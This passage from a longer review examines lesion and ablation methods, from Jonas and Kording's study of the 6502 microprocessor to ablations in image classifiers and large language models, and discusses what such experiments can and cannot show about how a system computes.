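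According to the blogger, Jonas replied that nobody can be sure the brain lacks a vast software layer. The blogger agrees that this is strictly true but thinks the clinical evidence suggests the brain has no such layer. That evidence is weaker than it looks. The chip does run software, yet disabling any one of 186 transistors still caused a selective loss, so a selective loss alone cannot show that the lost function is built into the damaged part. The lesions also differ greatly in scale, because a stroke destroys a whole region of tissue, while Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time.

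A reader's comment under the post illustrates the mismatch with a general-purpose computer simulating a neural network that recognises cats. The computer updates the simulated neurons one after another using the same circuits, so a broken transistor may affect every neuron. The biological equivalent would be deleting a gene from all the neurons, not removing a single neuron. If this is right, transistors are the wrong parts to damage to explain Donkey Kong, though they are still the right parts for explaining how the chip adds or stores a byte. The blogger suggests testing lesions against such general computing functions.

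### Booting a game as a behaviour

The coarseness of the behaviour also bothered Benster, who compares the chip study with an experiment on larval zebrafish by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article for Stanford's neuroscience institute. These fish try to hold their position in a current, so the team moved a striped pattern beneath them to simulate flowing water and imaged nearly all the neurons in the brain as the fish swam. The team then identified small groups of neurons whose activity followed the pattern or the tail movements, destroyed some of these groups with a laser, and measured how the swimming changed. In some cases the fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but in another they swam more often, although the team had destroyed part of an area thought to be important for swimming.

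Benster sees this as a difference between brains and computers, because damage to neurons tends to change behaviour subtly, while damage to transistors leaves a program either running or crashed. But part of the contrast comes from what was measured. Vladimirov's team recorded how often and how hard the fish swam, whereas Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first frame appeared. If Jonas and Kording had compared the pictures pixel by pixel, they might well have found subtle effects too.

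Jonas and Kording recommend tasks that isolate one computation, but they defend the games as the chip's equivalent of natural behaviour, which neuroscientists increasingly want to study. They argue that even a simple laboratory task involves attention, several senses and movement, and may engage a wider range of computation than a game does on the processor. Neuroscientists cannot make an animal's brain repeat a single operation, so Jonas and Kording chose not to make the chip do so.

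That makes the comparison fair to biology, but the study cannot show what lesions would reveal under better control. An experimenter could run one program that only adds and another that only applies a logical AND to pairs of bytes. Both would need the clock and the circuits that fetch instructions. If disabling a transistor disrupted addition but not AND, that transistor would probably belong to the circuits that carry digits or to the part of the decoder that selects addition.

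Benster also complains that the study left out stimulation. Vladimirov's team went on to activate small groups of neurons directly and map which others responded. On a chip, Benster suggests, one could start by varying the voltages at a single transistor, then probe a handful together to learn the logic gates, then set the inputs of a small circuit and read its outputs. Finally, the wiring diagram would show how the pieces fit together. This could work for an adder. A circuit that adds two bytes and a carry has 17 binary inputs, so a simulator could try all 2¹⁷ (131,072) input patterns.

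Choosing the 17 wires is difficult because even a correct list of which transistors affect which does not show where one circuit ends and the next begins. Benster acknowledges that the brain poses the same problem, since nobody knows what its modules are or even whether a hierarchy of modules can describe it.

### Methods without hypotheses

Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, a paper about tinnitus, argue that a good experimenter would never have run the analyses this way. They argue that the analyses lacked a hypothesis, such as that the chip does arithmetic and must therefore contain adders.

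Jonas and Kording suggest the same search. They would isolate part of the chip, as physiologists do with a slice of brain tissue, then control its inputs and watch its outputs. But someone watching an Atari draw a gorilla on a screen has no particular reason to think of binary arithmetic. The number of possible models of the brain is enormous, and they would be impressed if any current large-scale theory matched it.

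Krauss and Schilling don't think hypotheses are enough either. They cite Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who warned that one cannot play twenty questions with nature and win. They mean that testing one verbal hypothesis after another will never reveal a mechanism. They want researchers to build working models that perform the task, compare the models' internal activity with the brain's, and revise or reject the models.

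The charge that the chip study attacks a straw man implies that no competent neuroscientist would have believed in a Donkey Kong transistor. That is probably true, but then the experimenter's background knowledge prevents the mistake, not the method. The study measures what the methods contribute without that knowledge. Jonas and Kording say they used the classic tools taught to graduate students, and Zador told Science News that the paper articulates what most thoughtful people in the field believe but haven't said aloud.

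### An engineer's standard of understanding

Jonas and Kording took their idea of a satisfying answer from computer architecture, but it's fair to ask why an outsider's account should match the designers' own. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns warns against treating understanding as all or nothing, and in the comments describes it as a gradual reduction of uncertainty. By that measure, even a vague and incomplete account is progress.

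Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a standard that doesn't depend on the designers' vocabulary. They model a system as a network of nodes, each of which computes a function of its inputs. An intervention changes one node's function at one moment. To show that they have reverse-engineered the system, an investigator must supply a short program that takes a desired input-output behaviour and returns a minimal set of interventions to produce it. The length limit rules out the brute-force solution of storing a simulation of the entire system. This matters for the 6502 because Jonas and Kording started with a perfect simulation, which nobody would call an explanation.

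Gurushankar and Grover prove, under certain assumptions, that no algorithm can meet the definition for every system. They use Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The proof doesn't rule out success on a particular circuit, and they work through some simple examples where reverse engineering is possible.

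This standard leads to much the same verdict on the chip as the engineers' standard. An investigator can use the lesion results to stop the games, but not to make the chip subtract whenever a program orders it to add. Someone who knew the decoder could do that by changing a few control signals at the right moment. A reader of the textbook account can also predict what the chip will do with a program that nobody has written yet, and none of the neuroscience analyses comes close to allowing that. So the engineers' standard was high, but it was not just a matter of the designers' taste.

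In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2023) proposes the more modest goal of explaining only how a change in neural circuits or activity produces a given change in behaviour. The lesion study did not meet even this goal.

### Correct findings as a starting point

Several of the chip findings were true, and research normally goes through many rounds. An investigator who had found the signal that marks reading and writing could record the bytes that arrive whenever the chip reads. Some of those bytes would reliably precede the same sequence of internal events, which would strongly suggest they were instructions. Jonas and Kording say that the results of dimensionality reduction should help to guide new experiments. They also insist that connectomics is not useless, because the simulation could not have been built without the wiring diagram.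 Jonas told Science News that analogous experiments on the brain aren't useless either.

The study therefore tested a single round of analysis and cannot show where further rounds would have led. Its false leads are still relevant to a longer programme. The regional rhythms and the brightness tuning looked as promising as the clock signal, and following up each one would have required a series of experiments. Those experiments might take an afternoon on a simulated chip, but they can take years in animals, where an experiment that would expose the mistake is often impossible.

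### What follows from the result

The chip study establishes that a standard method can produce brain-like output on a system that the method leaves unexplained. The resemblance of a result to familiar findings about the brain is therefore no evidence that the method has explained anything. How much a result supports one specific account is a separate matter, which the usual rule for updating odds makes clear:

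odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the account is true) / P(result if the account is false)

The chip is very probably not in a critical state, yet it produces something similar to the power law that is claimed to reveal such a state in the brain. The probability of seeing this pattern in a non-critical system is therefore not negligible, but estimating it would require looking at many such systems, not just one processor. Researchers who use artificial networks as models of the brain usually count it in a network's favour if it reproduces neural recordings well. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) raise the related question of whether this really validates one design over another.

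The methods could fail on a microprocessor and still work on brains. Jonas and Kording ask how anyone could expect a method to work on the brain if it cannot deal with a simple processor. This argument is persuasive only if the brain is at least as hard to analyse as the processor in every respect that matters to the method, and specialisation is a plausible exception. Jonas and Kording themselves note that damage to a single neuron called H1 in a fly, or to single interneurons in *C. elegans*, can have marked effects on behaviour.

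Some writers have drawn far more from Jonas and Kording's study. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) says that every pattern found on the chip was statistically real but none was computationally informative, which overlooks the clock and the read-write signal. Seol then accuses AI interpretability research of repeating the mistake by mapping correlations onto networks, and gives activation patching as one example. But activation patching is an intervention, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal activity and observe the effect on the output. As a remedy, Seol proposes a theory linking the cellular structure of tissue to its function. That may be a good idea, but Jonas and Kording didn't try it, so their results can't support it.

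### Artificial networks as the test system

Lindsay accepted in 2022 that the tools of neuroscience need testing and proposed trained artificial networks as a better test system. She thinks many of the tools suit these networks because systems neuroscientists already picture the brain as roughly a population of simple input-output devices. This makes the test fairer to the tools, but if brains don't work this way, a tool could work on networks and still fail on animals.

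The proposal does not cover some methods. To study how noise is shared between units, an experimenter would have to add the noise, and the results would depend on how it was added. Lindsay also thinks it would be difficult to reproduce studies of oscillations and local field potentials properly. Unlike most artificial networks, the chip has a clock and a physical layout, so it can serve as a warning about those methods.

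Neuroscientists often attribute whatever they cannot explain to chemical signals they didn't measure or to input from a region they didn't record. Researchers can record everything in an artificial network, which rules out these explanations.

Nobody knows what procedure a trained network follows, and Lindsay counts this as an advantage in a test system. An analyst who already knows the answer may be guided by that knowledge and credit the method instead. Jonas and Kording's identification of the read-write component is an example. Lindsay also argues that people tend to invent simple test systems. Methods developed on them may become good at finding the tidy mechanisms that researchers expect, while networks and brains may use procedures that nobody has thought of. Finding an unexpected mechanism would be much stronger evidence for a method than recovering a familiar one.

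Without an answer sheet, the check has to come from experiment. Lindsay illustrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise, and a method called demixed principal component analysis. The method treats the network's average response to digit *d* with noise type *n* as a sum of parts:

response(d, n) = overall average + part due to d + part due to n + part due to the combination

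The analysis then looks for a few activity patterns that each reflect mainly one of these parts. If every pattern remains a mixture, the analysis has failed. If the patterns separate, the analyst can hypothesize that the network keeps information about the digit separate from information about the noise. To test this, the analyst reconstructs one layer's activity without the noise patterns and runs the rest of the network on the result. If the hypothesis is right, the network should classify the digits more accurately.

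Lindsay grades the outcomes on four levels, from lowest to highest: results that nobody can interpret, results that offer some intuition but no next step, results that lead to a specific experiment, and results that the experiment confirms. She wants researchers to run each tool on many networks and tasks, choose the combinations in advance, and report failures as well as successes. She doesn't count a feeling of insight, and she quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's observation that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

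The top grade is only reliable if the experiment is sound. In the digit example, removing almost any pattern that carries little information about the digits might improve accuracy, so the analyst would need to remove other patterns of similar strength for comparison. Accuracy might also fall even if the hypothesis is correct, because the altered activity is unlike anything the later layers received in training.

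Lindsay already had examples of artificial networks revealing weaknesses in neuroscience methods. Strong selectivity in single units was a poor guide to performance, and some features of a network unrelated to its function influenced the results of representational similarity analysis. At a workshop at New York University in March 2023, she proposed merging the study of brains and artificial networks into one field. According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, she told the audience that neuroscience would benefit most, because in her opinion it was not delivering. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), which Lindsay wrote with the computer scientist David Bau of Northeastern University, proposes applying the methods of neuroscience to artificial networks to test the methods themselves.

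### The case for knowing the answer

Experiments can confirm an analyst's findings but are bad at revealing what the analyst has missed. Someone who knew nothing about processors might find the 6502's clock signal and correctly predict that stopping it would freeze the chip. That finding would earn Lindsay's top grade, yet the researcher might never learn that the chip follows stored instructions. Jonas and Kording could report that omission because they knew the chip's design. Knowing the right answers also lets researchers score a method exactly, as Wang and Kording did for Granger causality.

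Hindsight can bias such tests, but a standard remedy is to have one group hold the answers while another does the analysis. Lindsay's worry about tidy test systems is harder to address.

It applies particularly to networks that researchers build to contain a known procedure. The main examples are compiled transformers. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, handles a text as a series of positions, and its attention layers let each position gather information from others. To make a compiled transformer, a programmer writes a short procedure using such operations, and a compiler calculates connection strengths that carry it out, without training.

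A network might compute, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. One layer marks every *x* with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention layer then averages the marks up to the current position. For the string *xaxx*, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A researcher testing a method on this network knows which units hold the marks, which hold the averages, and in what order the steps occur. This provides ground truth about the procedure, which is what most neuroscientists care about and is usually unknown for trained networks.

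But a compiled network is an easier test than a trained one, because a compiler can give each quantity its own place, whereas training may spread it over many units that also do other work. Failure on a compiled network is therefore strong evidence against a method, while success shows only that the method can recover a procedure from a tidy network. It still needs to be tested on a trained one.

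Researchers can also use a known organisation to test how well a method finds relations between parts. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a learning system tries to recover the known organisation of a network by lesioning it. The system sees the results of all 24 possible single lesions, but only some of the 276 possible pairs. Most pairs are chosen based on overlapping connections, correlated activity and the damage from single lesions, and 15% of the budget goes to random exploration.

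Pairs of units matter because units can be redundant. If two units back each other up, removing either one does little but removing both does a lot, so the sum of the two single effects underestimates the effect of removing both. The experiment uses that sum as a baseline, which a method has to beat at identifying redundant pairs and pairs that work only in combination. For finding critical single units, the target set in advance is only to do better than chance.

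## Lesions in artificial neural networks

To lesion an artificial network, a researcher tests the trained network, disables some of its units, and repeats the test with everything else unchanged. This is also called an ablation study, but machine-learning papers use that term for other experiments too. As *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out, engineers often remove a new component only to show that it improved the system. The experiments below aim to learn how the network works inside. Because lesions in software are easy to make and undo, researchers can try many combinations of them and record how the surviving units react.

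### What replaces the missing activity

A researcher who ablates a unit has to replace its output with another value, because other units still take that output as input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists four common choices: zero, the unit's average activity over many inputs, its normal activity plus random noise, and its activity on a different input, which researchers call resample ablation.

The choice of replacement value can change the result of a lesion. Suppose a unit has an activity of 10 on every input, and the next layer depends on that constant. Setting the unit to zero may ruin the network's performance, but using its average or its value on another input changes nothing, since both are 10. Suppose instead that the unit has an activity of 10 for pictures of cats and 12 for pictures of dogs, and the network answers "dog" whenever the activity is above 11. Setting the unit to zero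 makes the network call every picture a cat, so a researcher who tested only cats would see no effect. If the researcher instead replaced the unit's activity on a cat picture with its value from another picture, the network would answer "dog" if that picture showed a dog and would still answer "cat" if it showed a cat.

Zeroing therefore tests whether the network depends on the unit's output at all, while averaging and resampling test whether it depends on the information that the unit's activity carries about the particular input. Zeroing can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the unusual state then causes some of the damage. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises the same concern about animal experiments, warning that adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that might not occur naturally. An average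 can also be a value that never occurs in normal use, such as 5 for a unit whose activity is always either 0 or 10. Resampled values do occur in normal use, but perhaps never together with the rest of the network's current activity.

### Two parts and every combination of lesions

Even a lesion that damages only its intended target can mislead a researcher who lesions one part at a time.

| Condition | System that needs A or B | System that needs A and B |
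|---|---|---|
| Both parts intact | Works | Works |
| A lesioned | Works | Fails |
| B lesioned | Works | Fails |
| Both lesioned | Fails | Fails |

A researcher who lesions one part of a two-part system at a time might conclude that neither part matters if the system needs only one of them, because no single lesion has any effect. If the system needs both, lesioning either one stops the system from working, and the researcher might credit each part with the whole function.

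One remedy is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to lesions, it averages a part's contribution over all combinations of the other parts. Imagine starting with every part disabled and restoring the parts one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of part *i* is the average rise in performance at the moment when *i* returns:

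γ_i = (1/n!) × Σ_R [v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R))]

Here *n* is the number of parts, R runs through all *n*! orders, S_i(R) is the set of parts restored before *i* in that order, and v is the system's performance with only those parts working.

Two parts can be restored in two orders. In the system that needs only A or B, restoring A first raises performance from 0 to 1, while restoring it second adds nothing, so A's value is 1/2. In the system that needs both, restoring A first adds nothing and restoring it second adds 1, so its value is again 1/2. The same holds for B. If performance is zero with everything disabled, Shapley values add up to the performance of the intact system, so two interchangeable parts must each get half, however they work together. Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish the two systems.

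A full table, which lists performance for every combination of working and lesioned parts, can distinguish a system with two redundant parts from one that needs both. Subtracting the performance with A alone and the performance with B alone from the performance with both gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if the parts are redundant and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 if the system needs both. But a full table for n parts has 2ⁿ rows, which means 1,024 for ten parts and more than a billion for thirty.

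*Lost in translation* argues that a factor in a complex system is typically a necessary part of a group of factors that is sufficient to produce a result, although other groups would produce it too. If a system needs either A and B together or C and D together, lesioning A alone does not stop it from working, but lesioning both A and C does.

### Pairs of units in a digit classifier

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues looked for redundancy by lesioning single units and pairs of units in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, and classified 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. They disabled a unit by setting all its incoming connections to zero, which in this network was equivalent to removing the unit.

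The units in the first hidden layer differed greatly in importance. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and by more than 80 points for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, while removing unit 6 lowered overall accuracy by only 1.4 points. Some lesions improved accuracy on particular digits. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7%. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had improved accuracy on many digits while lowering it on a few. The damaged network may instead have answered "5" more often, which would get more fives right without making it better at recognising them.

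Some pairs of lesions did more damage than the two single lesions added together. When Meyes and colleagues removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, all of which it had classified correctly after either single lesion. They conclude that the two units held the same information redundantly. The result is consistent with redundancy but does not establish it, because they counted only right and wrong answers. Suppose the score for the correct digit is 3 points ahead of the next best, and each unit contributes 2 of those points. Losing one unit leaves a lead of 1 and a correct answer. Losing both puts the correct digit 1 point behind. In this example, the units' contributions add together, and neither unit is a backup for the other. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring how the scores change.

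The team also trained 20 more networks of the same design from different random starting points. Some digits tended to depend more on a few units than other digits did, but the pattern varied from network to network. A lesion map of one trained network is therefore an unreliable guide to another, even one with the same layout and task.

Meyes and colleagues then tested VGG-19, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed groups of filters (sets of units that detect the same pattern at different places in an image) and found that two layers were far more sensitive to this damage than the rest. After removing a quarter of the filters in one of these layers, they retrained the later part of the network. One pass through the training images brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. They repeated the damage and retraining until about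 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy after retraining was still less than four points below the original.

This recovery shows that the surviving filters could learn the lost function, but not that they already performed it before the damage. Neurologists face a similar problem when testing a patient months after a stroke. The brain may have reorganised by then, so the test measures the combined effects of damage and recovery.

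### A game-playing network with 19 neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a much smaller network, which allowed a more thorough search. They used a program that imitates evolution to produce a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders, one of the games in the 6502 lesion study. A separate network compressed the screen into a few numbers as input for the game-playing network. This network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for human players, so it had learned the game only moderately well.

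Fakhar and Hilgetag first disabled each neuron and each connection separately. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. The two methods gave conflicting results for a neuron labelled 0. Removing it had almost no effect on the score, but it was the most important neuron according to the Shapley values. Cutting one of its 11 connections, a link from the neuron back to itself, also did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network.

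The wiring explains the contradiction. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input neuron labelled −4 excites neuron 0, which also has an inhibitory connection to itself.

| Lesion | Effect on neuron 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Link from neuron 0 to itself | Becomes overactive, so the player too often does nothing | Falls sharply |
| Input from neuron −4 | Stays quiet | Hardly changes |
| Both of these connections | Stays quiet | Recovers |
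| The whole neuron | Silent | Hardly changes |

Neuroscientists call a similar pattern in cats the Sprague effect, in which one lesion disrupts a behaviour and a second restores it. The network needs the self-link to play the game only while the input from neuron −4 is present. A researcher who made only single lesions would have missed this condition and called the self-link necessary.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons. The lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most, so the two measures seemed to confirm each other. But the change in correlations was unrelated to the Shapley values.

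The single lesions correctly showed what the intact network does when it loses one part, and removing neuron 0 really is harmless, so Fakhar and Hilgetag are too harsh in describing the results as biased. A Shapley value instead averages the effect of removing a part over networks that are typically already missing half of their other parts. The behaviour of such badly damaged networks may be a poor guide to how the intact one plays.

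The Shapley values also did not explain the self-link. The researchers acknowledge that these values measure how much a part contributes, not what it computes. Their analysis of pairs led them to the right two connections, and they then worked out the mechanism from the wiring and the recorded activity. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up written with Kording, used combined lesions to examine whether a unit's activity indicates its contribution. As the title suggests, the two can differ because later parts of the network transform the activity.

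### Later layers make up for the loss

The game-playing network had fixed connections, so it could not repair itself by learning. But a network with fixed connections can still compensate for damage if its later layers respond to the earlier layers' output.

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines a score for every possible next word. A layer can affect a word's score directly, through what it adds to the sum, and indirectly, through later layers that take the sum as input. Ablating the layer and recomputing the later layers' outputs gives its total effect, which includes both.

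McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that required recalling a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the output it had produced on other prompts, using 15 alternatives because the results varied considerably between them. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

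The reason was that later layers changed their contributions. The change in the score of the model's preferred word is the sum of two parts:

total change = loss of the layer's own contribution + change in the contributions of later layers

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for an ablated layer. The effect was strongest in the middle of the model, where later layers restored about 70% of what the ablation removed from the score. If a layer there had been adding 10 points, ablating it would lower the score by only about 3.

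They identified two sources of this compensation. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads. The other source was a set of late MLP layers, which, unlike attention layers, process each position separately. These layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, but they lowered it less after the ablation.

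A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant, because the part may do a lot and the model may have a good substitute for it. McGrath and colleagues add that more important parts may be more robust to ablation. If so, ranking parts by the damage their loss causes would systematically underrate some of the most important ones.

Such substitutes are surprising because nobody ablates a model's layers in normal use. Other researchers had seen similar backups in the older model GPT-2 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. But McGrath and colleagues trained their model without dropout, so it cannot be the whole explanation. They speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident and so favors robustness, but they did not test this.

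More recent work suggests that some of the compensation may not be a response to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even during ordinary use. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two layers push the running total in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers and was as low as −0.4 in some cases. The pattern was absent early in training and developed as training went on. When the team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

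This would make an ablation look less harmful than it is. Suppose a layer adds 10 points and the next layer normally takes 3 away. Without the first layer there is nothing to correct, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, although nothing has been repaired. The late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied behave much like this. However, Patrawala and colleagues found the corrections mainly in the first two-thirds of each model, and they found none in GPT-2, where researchers first discovered the backups. Their finding also doesn't explain why an attention layer would increase its contribution after an ablation.

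### A "language network" found with a test from brain imaging

The studies described so far did not select particular units to lesion, whereas neuroscientists usually choose a target first. To find the language areas in a person's brain, they use a localiser, a short scan in which the person reads sentences and strings of non-words. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up that person's language network. Damage confined to these areas impairs language but leaves arithmetic and general reasoning largely intact.

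AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. They presented each model with 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the units at the output of every layer, and ranked them by how reliably they responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 such units in each of its 32 layers, or 131,072 in all, so the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

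The team then ablated the top 0.125% to 1% of units in ten models and compared the effects with those of ablating the same number of random units. Ablating the top 0.125% lowered the models' scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. After losing the top 1%, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool" over and over. It still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" after a random ablation of the same size.

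The effect appeared in all ten models, which is good evidence that the selected units matter for language. The evidence for a parallel with the brain is weaker. Scientists regard the human language network as specialised partly because people can lose language and still reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show this in the models, because a model without its language units cannot process questions posed in words and so fails every task. Units that a model needs for all text may do something more basic than language. Random units are also an easy comparison, and a stricter test would ablate units that are equally active but do not distinguish sentences from non-words.

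Other studies have looked for units with narrower roles in grammar. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected neurons in Llama 3 important for particular parts of speech. Ablating the key neurons for verbs changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports overlap between the units for different kinds of agreement, such as the subject-verb agreement that requires "the keys are" rather than "the keys is".

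### Conflicting results on reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other human brain networks. One network is active during demanding tasks such as hard arithmetic, and the other during reasoning about what other people believe (theory of mind). Only three of ten models seemed to have specialised units for mathematics, and only four for theory of mind.

A larger study by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had more negative results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers set the 1% of units ranked highest by a localiser to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units and the units that responded least. Ablating the selected units did not do significantly more harm than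 both alternatives on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, ablating the least responsive units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units from the mathematics localiser did more harm than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localiser.

The small number of stimuli may be part of the problem. The theory-of-mind localiser compares only ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps. It selects the top 1% of units whether or not the model has a specialised network. If none of the 131,072 units in a Llama model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1,300 would still pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance, as many as the localiser selects.

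Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their response to a type of text. The study covered 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the team wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail and had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron inside the MLP layers:

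score = (activity on the original − activity on the altered problem) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

This estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activity with its activity from the altered problem. To check the estimates, the team made this replacement in the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the model's accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

| Neurons ablated | Average drop on other tasks in the same domain | Average drop on tasks in other domains |
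|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. Ablating the neurons by setting them to zero or to their average gave similar results.

This suggests that Jamaa and colleagues found a weakness in the localiser rather than a lack of specialisation in the models. A unit can respond strongly to stories about beliefs without influencing the answers to questions about them. But the two studies also used different models, units and tests, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains their different results.

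The result for language contrasts even more with the earlier one. AlKhamissi and colleagues' lesions left their models incapable of any task in words. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, their models made grammatical errors but could reason almost as well as before. The two groups probably removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which can pick out anything a model needs to process ordinary text. Han and colleagues used pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are", which pick out neurons that matter for one grammatical distinction, and a model that gets its verbs wrong can still follow an argument.

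Han and colleagues conclude that the models have developed the same modular organisation as the human brain. The lesion results support the idea that different groups of neurons handle different tasks, but the match with the brain is less certain. The researchers assigned tasks to domains according to what neuroscientists know about each brain network, and many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. Some tasks within a domain are also near-duplicates, such as the same kind of sum in figures and in words, which probably raises the within-domain average. Lesioning the social-reasoning neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, a modest drop if those neurons form a module.

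### From an effect to a computation

Even a large and specific drop in performance does not show what the ablated neurons compute. *Causal Abstraction* makes this precise by treating an ablation as a test of a very simple model whose three variables are an input, an output, and a binary switch for whether the part is intact. The model does not represent what the part does, so confirming it shows only that the part has a causal effect on the task under the chosen type of ablation.

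Suppose ablating a group of neurons stops a language model from adding 27 and 15. The neurons might hold the carried 1, hold one of the two numbers, register that the task is addition, or just keep the running total at a size that later layers can handle. Ablating them would cause wrong answers in all four cases. More lesions, or a Shapley value for every neuron, would show how the neurons depend on one another but would not by themselves identify what any of them represents.

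A more specific replacement can better test whether the neurons hold the carried 1. One could give them the activity they have when the model adds 22 and 15, a sum without a carry. If they hold the carried 1, the model should then answer 32 instead of 42. Few other hypotheses predict this mistake, so finding it across many sums would be strong evidence that the neurons hold the carry. A model that adds by rotating points on a helix, as Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, might have no neurons that pass this test, even though ablation would readily find neurons it needs for addition.

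Fakhar and Hilgetag similarly recommend using single lesions less for mapping functions onto parts and more for testing hypotheses. The hypotheses have to come from other sources, such as the network's wiring, a theory of the task or recordings that show what the units respond to.

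## Whether a unit's selectivity shows its importance

Researchers often base hypotheses about a unit's job on recordings, but a unit's selectivity does not always show what it is used for. A cell in a monkey's visual cortex might fire strongly for faces and weakly for everything else even if the monkey does not use it to recognise faces. The activity of some transistors on the 6502 followed the brightness of a pixel, but it would be a mistake to infer their job from this. Finding out how often such inferences are wrong would require recording many units, removing each in turn and measuring the damage, which is hardly possible in an animal.

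Image classifiers make it easy to test whether a unit's selectivity shows its importance. Every image has a label, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall", and the network's only task is to produce that label. Researchers can therefore use the same categories to describe which images a unit responds to and which ones the network misclassifies when the unit is removed.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience:

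selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average activity is the same for every class and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. Two invented units in a network with five classes show how the index works.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Ship | Truck | Mean of the other four | Selectivity |
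|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Unit B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | (6 − 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.2 |

Both units prefer cats, but only unit A would strike an experimenter as a "cat cell".

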